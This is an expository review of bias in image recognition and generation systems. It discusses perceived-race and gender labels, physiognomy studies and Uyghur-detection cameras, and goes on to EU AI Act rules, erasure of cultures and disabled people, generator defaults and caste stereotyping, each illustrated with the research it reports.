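Sometimes the race that other people perceive is what matters. A police officer who stops drivers because they look Black is acting on their appearance, however they identify themselves. Hanna and colleagues therefore distinguish between several things that researchers call "race". Self-identified race suits a study of voting or friendship, while race as judged by observers suits a study of profiling or discrimination in public places. Using the wrong measure can hide the inequality that the researcher is looking for.

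Hanna and colleagues argue against abolishing racial categories as well as against using them carelessly. They reject a proposal to replace race with groups that an algorithm finds in segregation data, because race, though socially made, still affects how people live. Auditors of image systems depend on perceived-race labels for the same reason. Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to justify the categories they pick and say who assigned them.

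Blind people have a different reason to want such labels. Sighted people usually form an impression of the gender and skin colour of the people in a photograph, and a description that leaves these out gives a blind reader less information. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees, who used descriptions and might also be misdescribed by them, were interested in hearing about race and gender where relevant but worried about software that guesses.

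According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), the team behind the Instagram study would like companies to drop gender labels and describe visible details instead, such as "long hair" or "make-up". This avoids a false claim about identity, but taggers already tend to describe men by their work and women by their looks, and replacing "woman" with "long hair" would make that worse. Most readers would also guess "woman" from the hair and make-up, so the label would still imply a gender. Descriptions that people write of themselves avoid both problems, but nobody can collect them from strangers in old photographs.

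### Reading character from a face

A gender label at least records how observers see someone, but calling someone a "criminal" is a claim about their conduct, which a portrait doesn't show. The belief that faces reveal character, called physiognomy, had a scientific following in the 19th century, when Francis Galton made composite photographs of convicts to look for a criminal type. Scheuerman and colleagues mention a company, Faception, that still tries to infer people's IQ and criminality from the shape of their faces.

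A program can sort photographs it has never seen into the right categories without detecting the trait those categories name. This counters an argument that modern defenders of physiognomy have and Galton lacked, which is that if a program can sort new photographs into criminals and non-criminals, the difference must be visible. Yang and colleagues trained a network to tell apart 143 categories of people in ImageNet, using 700 pictures of each. It got 55.9% of the test pictures right overall, but 89% in the category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. No photograph of such a person exists. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, the workers checking the pictures had accepted them, and the network had learned the artefacts' distinctive colours and shapes.

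High accuracy shows that the two groups of photographs differ, but the difference may not be in the face or have anything to do with the trait. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported in 2016 that a network could separate criminals from non-criminals with almost 90% accuracy, using 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men. The 730 photographs of criminals came from the police, and the others came from the web. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly and wore white collars. A man chooses his clothes and expression for a picture he puts online, so the network may have learned little more than whether a photograph came from the police or the web.

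Criminality labels taken from police files record whom the police suspected or arrested, so better photographs wouldn't correct them. If the police arrest members of one ethnic group more readily, a network trained on these labels will learn to associate that group's appearance with criminality.

The best-known study of sexuality is harder to dismiss than Wu and Zhang's, because all its photographs came from the same kind of source. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski took photographs from an American dating site and showed a classifier pairs of men, one gay and one straight. In 2018 they reported that it picked out the gay man 81% of the time from one photograph of each man, and 91% of the time from five. For women the figures were 71% and 83%. They thought the results were consistent with a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexuality and the face.

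Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied with a survey of 8,000 Americans, in which gay and straight people gave different answers about make-up, glasses and facial hair. They also argued that the two groups hold the camera at different angles, which changes the apparent shape of a face. In a 2019 replication, John Leuner blurred the photographs so heavily that the facial features disappeared, and a classifier still predicted sexual orientation better than chance. This shows that a classifier can succeed without relying on a difference in the face itself, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

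Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well such a program would work in a population where the groups differ greatly in size. Wang and Kosinski simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with at least five photographs of each man. The classifier chose correctly in 91% of pairs, but of the 100 men it rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight.

Even if the software relies on glasses and camera angles, it can expose someone as gay in a country that punishes homosexuality, and straight men it misclassified would be in danger too. Wang and Kosinski presented their work as a warning about this risk, which exists whether or not their biological explanation is correct.

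### Cameras that look for an ethnic group

Surveillance companies have sold ethnicity detection as a feature. Scheuerman and colleagues describe how the Chinese government monitors Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China, with face-analysis software trained to pick out people who look Uyghur. The authorities there have detained large numbers of Uyghurs in camps.

The trade publication IPVM reported in November 2019 that the camera maker Hikvision had advertised one such product on its Chinese website. Hikvision claimed the camera could analyse a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with at least 90% accuracy. It removed the page after IPVM asked about it. The following year IPVM and The Washington Post reported on a Huawei document about a 2018 test of face-recognition software from another Chinese firm, Megvii. The functions that passed included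 a "Uighur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups.

An advertisement doesn't prove that a camera works, but police had used software of this kind. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had screened faces for Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month.

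An ethnicity alarm does its worst damage when it is right, because the police then know whom to follow, whereas a gender classifier harms trans people mainly when it is wrong about them. A less biased training set would make the alarm more effective, so better accuracy would not answer the objection to it. Its errors also hurt people. Anyone the camera takes for a Uyghur may get the same treatment, so for this use it hardly matters whether the label describes identity or appearance.

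### What companies and the EU have changed

In February 2020 Google told customers that its Vision service would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because gender can't be determined from appearance. When Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested the service, its gender labels came from the general tagger, as Google had no dedicated gender classifier. The tagger had labelled a trans man with long hair and red lipstick "lady".

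Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that it would retire the parts of its face-analysis service that inferred emotion, gender and age. Existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft kept the features for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. It also withdrew the labels for hair and make-up, which the Colorado team had suggested as a replacement for gender.

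Amazon kept its gender classifier, and its documentation notes that the result describes appearance, not identity. Withdrawing a classifier also has no effect on models that describe images in sentences. A model that describes a photograph as "a woman in a headscarf" has classified someone's gender, and it has no separate gender feature to switch off.

The European Union's AI Act regulates biometric categorisation, which it defines as assigning people to categories based on biometric data, such as measurements of the face. The definition excludes systems that are a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service, for example a filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on them. Three sets of rules apply to all other biometric categorisation systems.

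| Rule | Scope | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Categorising individuals to infer race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Telling people that a categorisation system is being used on them, with an exception for lawful crime detection | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | Categorisation by other sensitive or protected attributes, where the Act doesn't ban it | 2 December 2027 |

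The dates come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards for companies weren't ready. Parliament backed the change in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval at the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). As of December 2026, the ban and the duty to inform are in force, and the high-risk requirements are due to apply in a year.

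The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so researchers can still sort a collection of faces by perceived race to check that it is balanced. It also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", and police are the main customers for ethnicity detection. The wording doesn't make clear whether police may sort only image collections or also people passing a camera. The list of banned inferences includes race but not ethnic origin, although EU data-protection law names both. A seller could therefore argue that a Uyghur alarm doesn't infer race, though a court would probably disagree.

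Inferring criminality falls under a separate ban, also in force since February 2025. It prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A police force that used a program like Wu and Zhang's to make such predictions, with no other evidence, would very likely violate the ban.

The Act's list of banned inferences does not include gender, so gender classifiers remain legal. They may not count as high-risk either. The Act's annex refers to "sensitive or protected attributes", which seems to include sex, but the preamble ties the phrase to the sensitive data listed in data-protection law, and that list includes sexual orientation but not sex or gender.

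## People and things the systems leave out

Users find it much harder to notice an omission than a wrong label. Every caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and not all of these omissions are erasure in Katzman and colleagues' sense. Nobody minds if a tagger ignores a light switch, for example, so a definition of erasure has to exclude ordinary selection.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, define erasure by comparison. A researcher who alleges it must name who or what is missing, what the output was supposed to reflect, and which unjust pattern the omission continues. They must also describe an alternative output that would continue the pattern less. The paper is about language systems, but the same requirements suit images, although it is hard to agree on what a better output from an image generator would be.

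Erasure takes three forms in image systems. A tagger that labels a doctor's hijab "bandage" fails to recognise it. A captioner that describes her as "a woman with cloth on her head" recognises the hijab only in generic terms. A generator that responds to the prompt "a doctor" with a hundred images, none showing a doctor in a hijab, fails to depict women like her, although the prompt didn't exclude them.

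Stereotyping, such as tagging her "nurse", applies a belief about a group, but the "bandage" label expresses no belief about Muslim women. The generic caption is true but tells the reader too little. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats narrow depiction as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping. The hundred doctors include no women in hijabs, so they show nothing false about them. Omission and stereotyping often occur together, though. Ten pictures of male pilots leave out women who fly and also repeat the belief that flying is a man's job.

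Qadri (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, counts both leaving a culture out and portraying it one-dimensionally as erasure.

### Household objects and wedding clothes

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), a study by Google researchers, measured recognition failures in two image classifiers that are now long out of date. One was trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures. The researchers asked paid workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched given labels and showed a community the workers belonged to. Both classifiers gave the bridegrooms in these pictures much lower scores for "bridegroom" than they gave the grooms in their standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier was likely to label the Indian grooms "chain mail", a kind of armour.

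ImageNet's standard categories include hardly any kinds of people besides grooms, so when the classifier failed to recognise a groom, it nearly always labelled him as an object or an animal.

Shankar and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the classifiers' errors. Among the ImageNet pictures whose country they could identify, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. For Open Images the figures were 32%, 2% and 1%. They published graphs of the classifiers' scores but no error rates, so the study doesn't show how often the classifiers labelled Indian grooms as armour. It also left unexplained why, in every case they examined, a map of the pixels that most affected the answer highlighted the groom's face, although most of the wrong labels named clothing.

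Two years later, Facebook researchers DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested how well computer vision systems recognise household objects. For *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, they used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at different income levels. Their version had 20,455 usable pictures in 117 categories, from 264 homes in 54 countries. They tested the services that Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft were selling in February 2019, and one research model. They counted an answer as correct if human judges thought any of a system's top five labels matched the category.

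All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six labelled a bar of soap in a Nepali home as food, with labels that included "cheese" and "burger". Among the 2,221 pictures from India alone, the systems also did better on those from richer homes.

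Vision-language models still had this gap in 2025. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on a later version of Dollar Street with 38,479 pictures from 63 countries. CLIP's match scores tended to rise with household income. The researchers then replaced the name of each object with its use, so that "bed" became "an object that provides a place to sleep". For each category they measured recall, the share of its pictures that the model found. CLIP found fewer pictures overall with the new labels, but the recall gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. For SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, the gap shrank by 11.

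If rewording the labels narrows the gap, the labels must have caused part of it. Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed" and a clay cooling pot under "refrigerator", so the dataset itself hides the pot behind the name of a Western appliance. Nwatu and colleagues used a language model to compare the categories with the objects in the pictures and found a mismatch in about 38% of cases on average. It is reasonable for a model not to match a clay pot with "refrigerator", but the test counts this as an error. DeVries and colleagues had noticed the same problem with refrigerators, so both studies probably overstate how often models fail to recognise what they are shown.

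Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled Dollar Street photographs, such as the calabash, and looked for them in the label sets of seven well-known datasets. Open Images, with almost 20,000 labels, had 61 of them, ImageNet had 8, and Dollar Street itself had only 5. Thirty-four were in none of the seven, although some may be there under other names.

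More accurate models don't seem to close the accuracy gap between pictures of richer and poorer homes. *STAMP* (2026) compared image models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures and found that the better ones were more accurate at every income level, but improved most on richer homes. A similar bias affects models that guess where a photograph was taken. According to *GeoBiaset* (2026), earlier research found that these models do much worse on pictures taken in Africa and tend to place them in richer countries.

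Some of these failures are what Shelby and colleagues would call quality-of-service harms rather than erasure. Soap matters little to anyone's identity, so a service that can't recognise it in Nepal is mainly a worse service for Nepalis. Wedding clothes matter much more to identity, and a family searching its photographs for "wedding" would find that the software hadn't labelled their own wedding as one.

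### The right culture but the wrong object

Modern models name more things correctly, which makes generic description harder to catch. A fluent paragraph about "a vase in the East Asian tradition" sounds expert even if it would fit a thousand other vases. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, devised a test for this, using 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the J. Paul Getty Museum:

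1. A vision-language model writes a description of the object from photographs and catalogue data.
2. An image generator draws the object from the description alone.
3. Another model looks at the drawing and names the culture it comes from.
4. The researchers compare that answer with the one the same model gives for the original photograph.

The recorded culture was identified correctly from 55% to 59% of the drawings based on five models' descriptions, compared with 52% of the photographs. But a model could identify the particular object from only 0.49% of the drawings. The descriptions kept what was typical of the culture but lost nearly everything that distinguished the individual object. One described visible yellow as gold, and another described a figure facing the viewer as seen from behind.

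The 0.49% is less bad than it sounds, because the model could identify only 2.67% of the objects from the photographs themselves. The generator may also have added typical details that weren't in the text. A comparison with museum staff is more informative. For the 230 objects that also had a description written by the museum, 33% of the museums' texts pointed to a particular object, compared with 8% to 13% of the models' texts. Curators had the advantage of knowing an object's history, but a reader who has only the model's text still usually can't tell which object it describes.

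Accuracy also differed by region. The model that named cultures was right for 80% of the photographs of East Asian objects and 25% of those of objects from the Americas. The museums' records list 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as American, but the models tended to classify them as European. Differences in wealth between countries don't explain these results on their own. Models can also misidentify a culture because its art resembles that of a more famous neighbour.

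### What generators draw for "a person"

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested which faces two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, produce when the prompt doesn't specify a person's appearance. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times per model in January 2026 and kept all 3,200 pictures.

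An automatic classifier estimated perceived gender, race and age. Balestri measured skin tone separately, because warm lighting can make the same skin look darker:

1. Adjust the picture's contrast and colours, treating the brightest part of the background as white.
2. Mask the face so that only skin remains, without the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils or lips.
3. Sort the skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour, and average the largest clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin.
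4. Find the closest match on standard scales, including the Fitzpatrick scale, on which type I is the palest.

| Prompt | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Skin types I–II, GPT | Skin types I–II, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 89.3% | 69.4% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 51.3% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 69.2% |

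Overall, 70.6% of the people GPT depicted were men, while 93.7% of Gemini's were women. GPT's results also differed greatly between prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. "A human being" was almost always a man, while "someone" was usually a woman. An audit that used only one of these prompts could have found a bias toward either men or women. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an older male bias, but the study had no way to test this.

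The classifier labelled nearly all the faces from both models as white (95.9% of Gemini's and 96.9% of GPT's). It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT's.

The skin measurements don't match these labels well. Only four of GPT's faces measured darker than type III, so at least 34 of the 38 people the classifier labelled Black had fairly light skin by the other method. About 33 of Gemini's faces fell into the two darkest types, and the classifier labelled none of them Black. At least one method must be inaccurate, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But both methods found very few dark-skinned people, roughly one picture in a hundred. The light-skinned default that Ghosh and Caliskan found in Stable Diffusion in 2023 was still present in newer commercial products, though Gemini no longer had the male default.

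The pictures also showed a narrow range of ages, though age gets less attention than race or gender. The average estimated age of the people shown was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and children and old people rarely appeared.

The systems also have defaults for objects. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) found that a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs, although most of the world eats something else and the word "standard" doesn't exclude other breakfasts.

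### Disabled people

Disabled people tend to be missing from pictures of people in general, and the pictures that do show them depict a narrow range. WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI's video generator with 25 prompts, each run ten times. Sora showed no visibly disabled people in response to open-ended prompts. For "a disabled person", it showed ten people in wheelchairs, none of them moving. The titles Sora gave these videos often described the person as "inspiring" or "empowering", though nobody in the videos was doing anything remarkable.

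Picturing disabled people in wheelchairs stereotypes them and leaves out most of them, since most don't use one. People with a range of disabilities had already complained about this in focus groups, where Mack and colleagues showed them generated pictures for *They Only Care to Show Us the Wheelchair* (2024). *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this early research and lists the main complaints: the models made disabled people look sad or lonely, showed little variety in age, race or gender, and sometimes made the equipment more prominent than the person using it. Another study it cites found that four popular models disproportionately drew disabled people as elderly, though old people were nearly absent from Balestri's pictures of "a person".

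In July 2025, Tian and colleagues measured what Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 depict by default when prompted for a "photo of a person with a disability". They generated 100 pictures per model for that prompt and 100 for each of three more specific prompts, then used CLIP to calculate the average cosine similarity between the generic and specific pictures.

| Generic prompt compared with | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
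|---|---|---|
| "a person with mobility impairment" | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "a blind person" | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| "a deaf person" | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In both models, "a person with a disability" looked most like someone with a mobility impairment, and the difference was larger in Stable Diffusion XL. CLIP scores also depend on backgrounds and lighting, so they don't measure how many pictures contained a wheelchair. WIRED counted wheelchairs and found them in all ten of its pictures, which is clearer evidence but a tiny sample.

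The same study compared how negatively the two models depicted people with depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. An automatic analysis rated the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88% of DALL-E 3's. But three human judges who compared pairs of pictures chose DALL-E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. DALL-E 3 drew more detailed scenes, which may have made the people in them look more unhappy.

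Vision-language models have nearly the opposite problem. They add too much when a user mentions disability. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) gave 15 models the 200 pictures made by Fraser and Kiritchenko. They asked for a plain description of each person, then asked nine more times about the same picture, each time adding that the person might have a certain kind of disability. In one example, a model described a person working at a tidy desk as "seemingly withdrawn and tense" only after the prompt mentioned mental health.

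A language model compared the paired answers and flagged inferences that the plain description didn't support. The rate ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 94.3% for Gemma-3-4B, and was around 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o's low rate is due in part to refusals, since it fully or partially declined to describe the person in 41.7% of cases.

The study prompted the models to take a possible disability into account, which effectively encouraged them to speculate. It did not run a more direct test of erasure, which would be to show models images of people with white canes or hearing aids and count how often the models mention these aids unprompted.

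### What a fair set of pictures would show

Sora's documentation acknowledges biased portrayals but warns that "overcorrections can be equally harmful", according to WIRED. A developer needs to know what mix of people would be right to tell a correction from an overcorrection. Liu and colleagues' definition raises the same question because it requires an alternative. There are at least four candidates: equal shares for every group, or shares that match the population of the user's country, the population of the world, or the people who do the job.

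Whether a result is evidence of bias can depend on the standard used to judge it. In WIRED's test, none of Sora's ten videos of "a pilot" showed a woman. If the standard is that half of the pilots should be women, this is strong evidence of bias, because a system that met the standard would produce ten videos without a woman only about once in a thousand tries. If the standard is the real share of women among pilots, and that share is 8% (an invented figure), a system that matched it would produce the same result 43% of the time, so the videos are almost no evidence of bias.

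The candidates differ even more for race or ethnicity. For example, a generator might draw 100 pilots, of whom 20 are women and 6 are South Asian. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Benchmark | Women expected | Verdict on 20 | South Asian people expected | Verdict on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | Too few | 14 | Too few |
| User's country | 50 | Too few | 6 | Right |
| World | 50 | Too few | 25 | Far too few |
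| Real pilots in that country | 8 | Too many | 3 | Too many |

Equal shares are less neutral than they sound, because they depend on how someone has divided people into groups. The 14 in the table comes from using seven groups, as FairFace does, and with four groups it would be 25. A very small group would also get as many pictures as a very large one, or none if it wasn't on the list.

The population of the user's country is a sensible guide to who should appear in a leaflet about a local clinic. It works less well for pictures published worldwide, and a developer may not know where the user is. Using the world's population instead avoids these problems, but a school in Nairobi or Oslo would get pictures of people who don't look like the population of its city.

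By Liu and colleagues' definition, pictures of an occupation can be statistically accurate and still erase women, because pictures that showed more women would do less to continue a pattern of exclusion. Where few women are pilots because airlines long refused to hire them, for example, copying the real share carries that exclusion into the pictures. The best argument for using the real share is honesty. If women are 8% of pilots, pictures in which half the pilots are women could suggest that airlines have solved a problem that remains. However, someone who types "a pilot" is seldom asking for employment statistics.

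Who should appear in a generated picture depends largely on what the picture is for. A historian illustrating a 1950s airline needs to show crews as they were then, while a school making a careers poster has good reason to show more women than now do the job. Users seldom make clear in the prompt which kind of picture they want. Some companies have changed who appears by adding ethnic or gender terms to prompts, but a model that does this for every request will sometimes give the historian an inaccurate picture.

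A request for "a person" names no occupation whose demographics could serve as the standard, and the world's population seems the most natural one because the words exclude nobody. Balestri's results fail by almost any standard. No country's population is 99% male, like GPT's human beings, or 99% female, like Gemini's persons. Some countries' populations could be 96% white, but the world's is far from that, since most people live in Asia.

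None of the four benchmarks works well for disability. Many disabilities can't be seen, so even a representative set of pictures would show a smaller share of visibly disabled people than the share of disabled people in the population. If developers added wheelchairs until the numbers matched, they would reinforce the stereotype that disabled people use wheelchairs.

A weaker standard sets no percentages and requires only that every sizeable group appear sometimes and that users who ask for a group get it. Sora repeatedly didn't meet the second requirement. WIRED asked for "a fat person running", and seven of the ten videos showed people who clearly weren't fat. For "an interracial relationship", seven showed a Black couple. When the reporters asked explicitly for one Black partner and one white partner, half the videos still showed two Black people, one in a black shirt and the other in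 a white one.

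## Cultures reduced to a few symbols

When a user names a country or a people, an image generator usually draws something recognisable. Its pictures can still misrepresent the people they show by getting facts wrong, showing too little variety or making hostile associations.

People who know a culture can confirm a factual error in how it is depicted from a single picture. Testers in *Going PLACES* reported a picture of the Hindu goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of a veena, the stringed instrument she traditionally holds.

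A narrow range of depictions can be seen only across many pictures. One picture of an Egyptian near a pyramid is unobjectionable, but a model that puts pyramids in every picture of Egypt leaves out almost everything Egyptians do. A single picture is enough to make a hostile association, which links a group with something people despise or fear, such as dirt or violence.

A narrow range of images can be inaccurate without being demeaning. If a model draws every Swiss home as a chalet, it misrepresents Switzerland, but hardly anyone will think less of the Swiss because of it. Drawing every Indian home as a shack is demeaning because it repeats a belief that Indians already have to correct when they travel.

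### What South Asian viewers objected to

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues showed generated pictures of South Asia to 36 people who knew the region well (*AI's Regimes of Representation*, 2023). Fifteen had ties to Pakistan, 13 to India and eight to Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and ten relied on their own experience of the culture.

Each participant joined two 90-minute discussions with people from the same country. The first was about good and bad depictions of their culture in the media. Participants then suggested prompts, along with festivals, artists and landmarks that a model should cover. The Google researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each on two of four models, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. In the second discussion, participants looked at four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

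Some complaints were about things the models couldn't draw. The models imitated Monet and Picasso recognisably, but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain. A request for "Heer Ranjha", a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, returned a man dressed like a king and no woman.

Participants also complained that the models defaulted to dominant cultures when the prompt left room for choice. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants found that a "South Asian family" wore Indian clothes. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the struggle for recognition of Bengali, contained Hindi writing. Indian participants saw mostly upper-caste, North Indian and Hindu customs in pictures of India.

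Participants also recognised stereotypes from films and news reports. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and a Pakistani participant said it left out the city's markets, frescos and old woodwork. Another thought the scenes looked 50 years out of date. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes.

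Four pictures per prompt are too few to show how often a model makes these mistakes, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim otherwise. All the participants spoke English, and the researchers think most may have come from the urban upper classes. The study is most useful as a list of faults to look for, because outsiders would miss many of them. For example, an auditor who doesn't know that Bengali has its own script would see nothing wrong with the Language Day pictures.

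### The same clothes for every activity

Some participants called the pictures exotic and complained of gaudy colours that made South Asia look separate from the rest of the world. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) define exoticism more precisely, as the exaggeration of certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accurate details. They made the testable prediction that these features would stay in the picture whatever else the prompt asked for.

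The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of people from 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, and from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The prompts described everyday situations such as cooking, hiking, buying groceries or playing tennis. The researchers used CLIP to compare the 25 pictures from each prompt with pictures of "a person from" the same country with no activity mentioned. A high similarity score means adding the activity hardly changed the picture.

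The 13 countries averaged 0.74, and the other three averaged 0.40. Scores among the 13 ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. The images showed Americans, Britons and Australians wearing polo shirts for golf and aprons for cooking. They showed people from Papua New Guinea shirtless with painted faces both when cooking and when sitting in an aeroplane, and Mexicans playing football in sombreros.

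CLIP compares whole pictures, and something as conspicuous as face paint may outweigh other differences, so the scores probably exaggerate how alike the pictures were. But even Colombia's score is well above the 0.42 for Britain and Australia, and the published examples are consistent with the scores.

In a smaller test, prompts for people wearing caps produced baseball caps for Americans but still produced feathered headgear for Indigenous Americans. Ghosh and colleagues give no count for this comparison, but it is harder to dismiss because the model drew the symbol even though the user had specified a cap. It also shows that exoticism isn't confined to poorer countries.

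### Caste

Caste is a hereditary hierarchy that has long determined people's status, and often their work, in South Asia. In the traditional Hindu order, Brahmins are priests, Kshatriyas rulers, Vaishyas traders and Shudras labourers. Dalits, whom others used to call "untouchables", are below all four, and Adivasis, the Indigenous peoples of India, are also outside the order. India has outlawed untouchability, but caste discrimination continues there and among Indians abroad.

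A face doesn't reveal someone's caste, so an image generator given a caste label has to rely on clothes, work and surroundings to depict it. In *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh (2024) examined how Stable Diffusion 2.1 does this. Ghosh used nine prompts for a front-facing image of a person from India, eight with a caste label and one without, and another nine that added "at work". Ghosh generated 100 pictures for each prompt and used CLIP to compare those from prompts with a caste label to those from prompts without one.

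| Label in the prompt | Similarity to "person from India" | Similarity to "person from India, at work" |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The default pictures of Indians therefore resembled the high-caste ones. Most people shown at work in both sets sat at desks or on chairs, with a laptop or a notebook. Nobody in the pictures labelled low-caste, Shudra, Adivasi or Dalit had a laptop or a notebook. They carried bricks, stacked wood, swept streets and worked in fields.

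The 0.37 for Dalits looks like the most extreme result partly because the model drew a crowd in 81% of those pictures, usually at a protest, and a crowd does not look much like a portrait. In the at-work pictures, which each showed one person, the score for Dalits was close to those for Shudras and Adivasis. The crowds are still a failure, because the prompt asked for one person. Ghosh mentions rallies for a Dalit politician in India's 2024 election as a possible source, but generated the pictures in January 2024, before the vote. Older protest photographs are a more likely source, since blue, the colour of several Dalit movements, also appeared in 81% of the pictures.

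None of the 800 pictures with these four labels showed a person with visible signs of wealth, or even a collared shirt. Ghosh uses this to answer the possible defence that the pictures are realistic because many people in these groups live in villages and work on farms. If only 1% of people in these groups owned a collared shirt, a model that showed the shirts in that proportion would leave them out of all 800 pictures about once in 3,000 tries, so the pictures are very unlikely to be a representative sample.

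*OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (Christopher, 2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, tested OpenAI's products in India, the company's second-largest market. For a prompt about Dalit behaviour, three of Sora's first ten images showed animals. The caste system treated Dalits as less than human, so this output is as plain a case of animalistic dehumanisation as the gorilla folder.

Ten images are too few to estimate frequency precisely, since three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. People also often use the word "behaviour" for animals, so a fair test of bias would put "Brahmin" into the same prompt and count again.

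Few users name a caste in a prompt, but many include people's names, and Indian surnames often indicate caste. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with 16 names, some with an upper-caste surname, some with a lower-caste surname, and others with an ambiguous surname or none. The prompts covered six parts of everyday life: food, education, work, worship, neighbourhood and migration. For each part, the researchers generated one picture of every person and two of every possible pair, producing 1,536 pictures in December 2025.

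In one example, a person with an upper-caste name smiles on a clean street, while a person with a lower-caste name holds a broom on a dirty one. In two examples where two people pray together, the person with the lower-caste name sits to the side while the other leads. Hindu gods appear on the walls of classrooms and workplaces that the prompts did not describe as Hindu. One picture has a banner that reads "Bhangi Colony", which includes the name of a lower-caste community that is also used as an insult.

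The researchers interpreted the pictures in detail but didn't count them, and they knew which names were which. Some of their readings would be hard to disprove. They take a potter without a surname as evidence that the model assigned her a low caste, and another person without a surname, who isn't working, as evidence that the model gave him a higher worth. Among 1,536 pictures, examples like these could turn up by chance. The banner is better evidence, because the model wrote a caste name into the scene when prompted with two people's names and an everyday activity. A count by people who couldn't see the names would show whether the brooms and laptops follow the same pattern.

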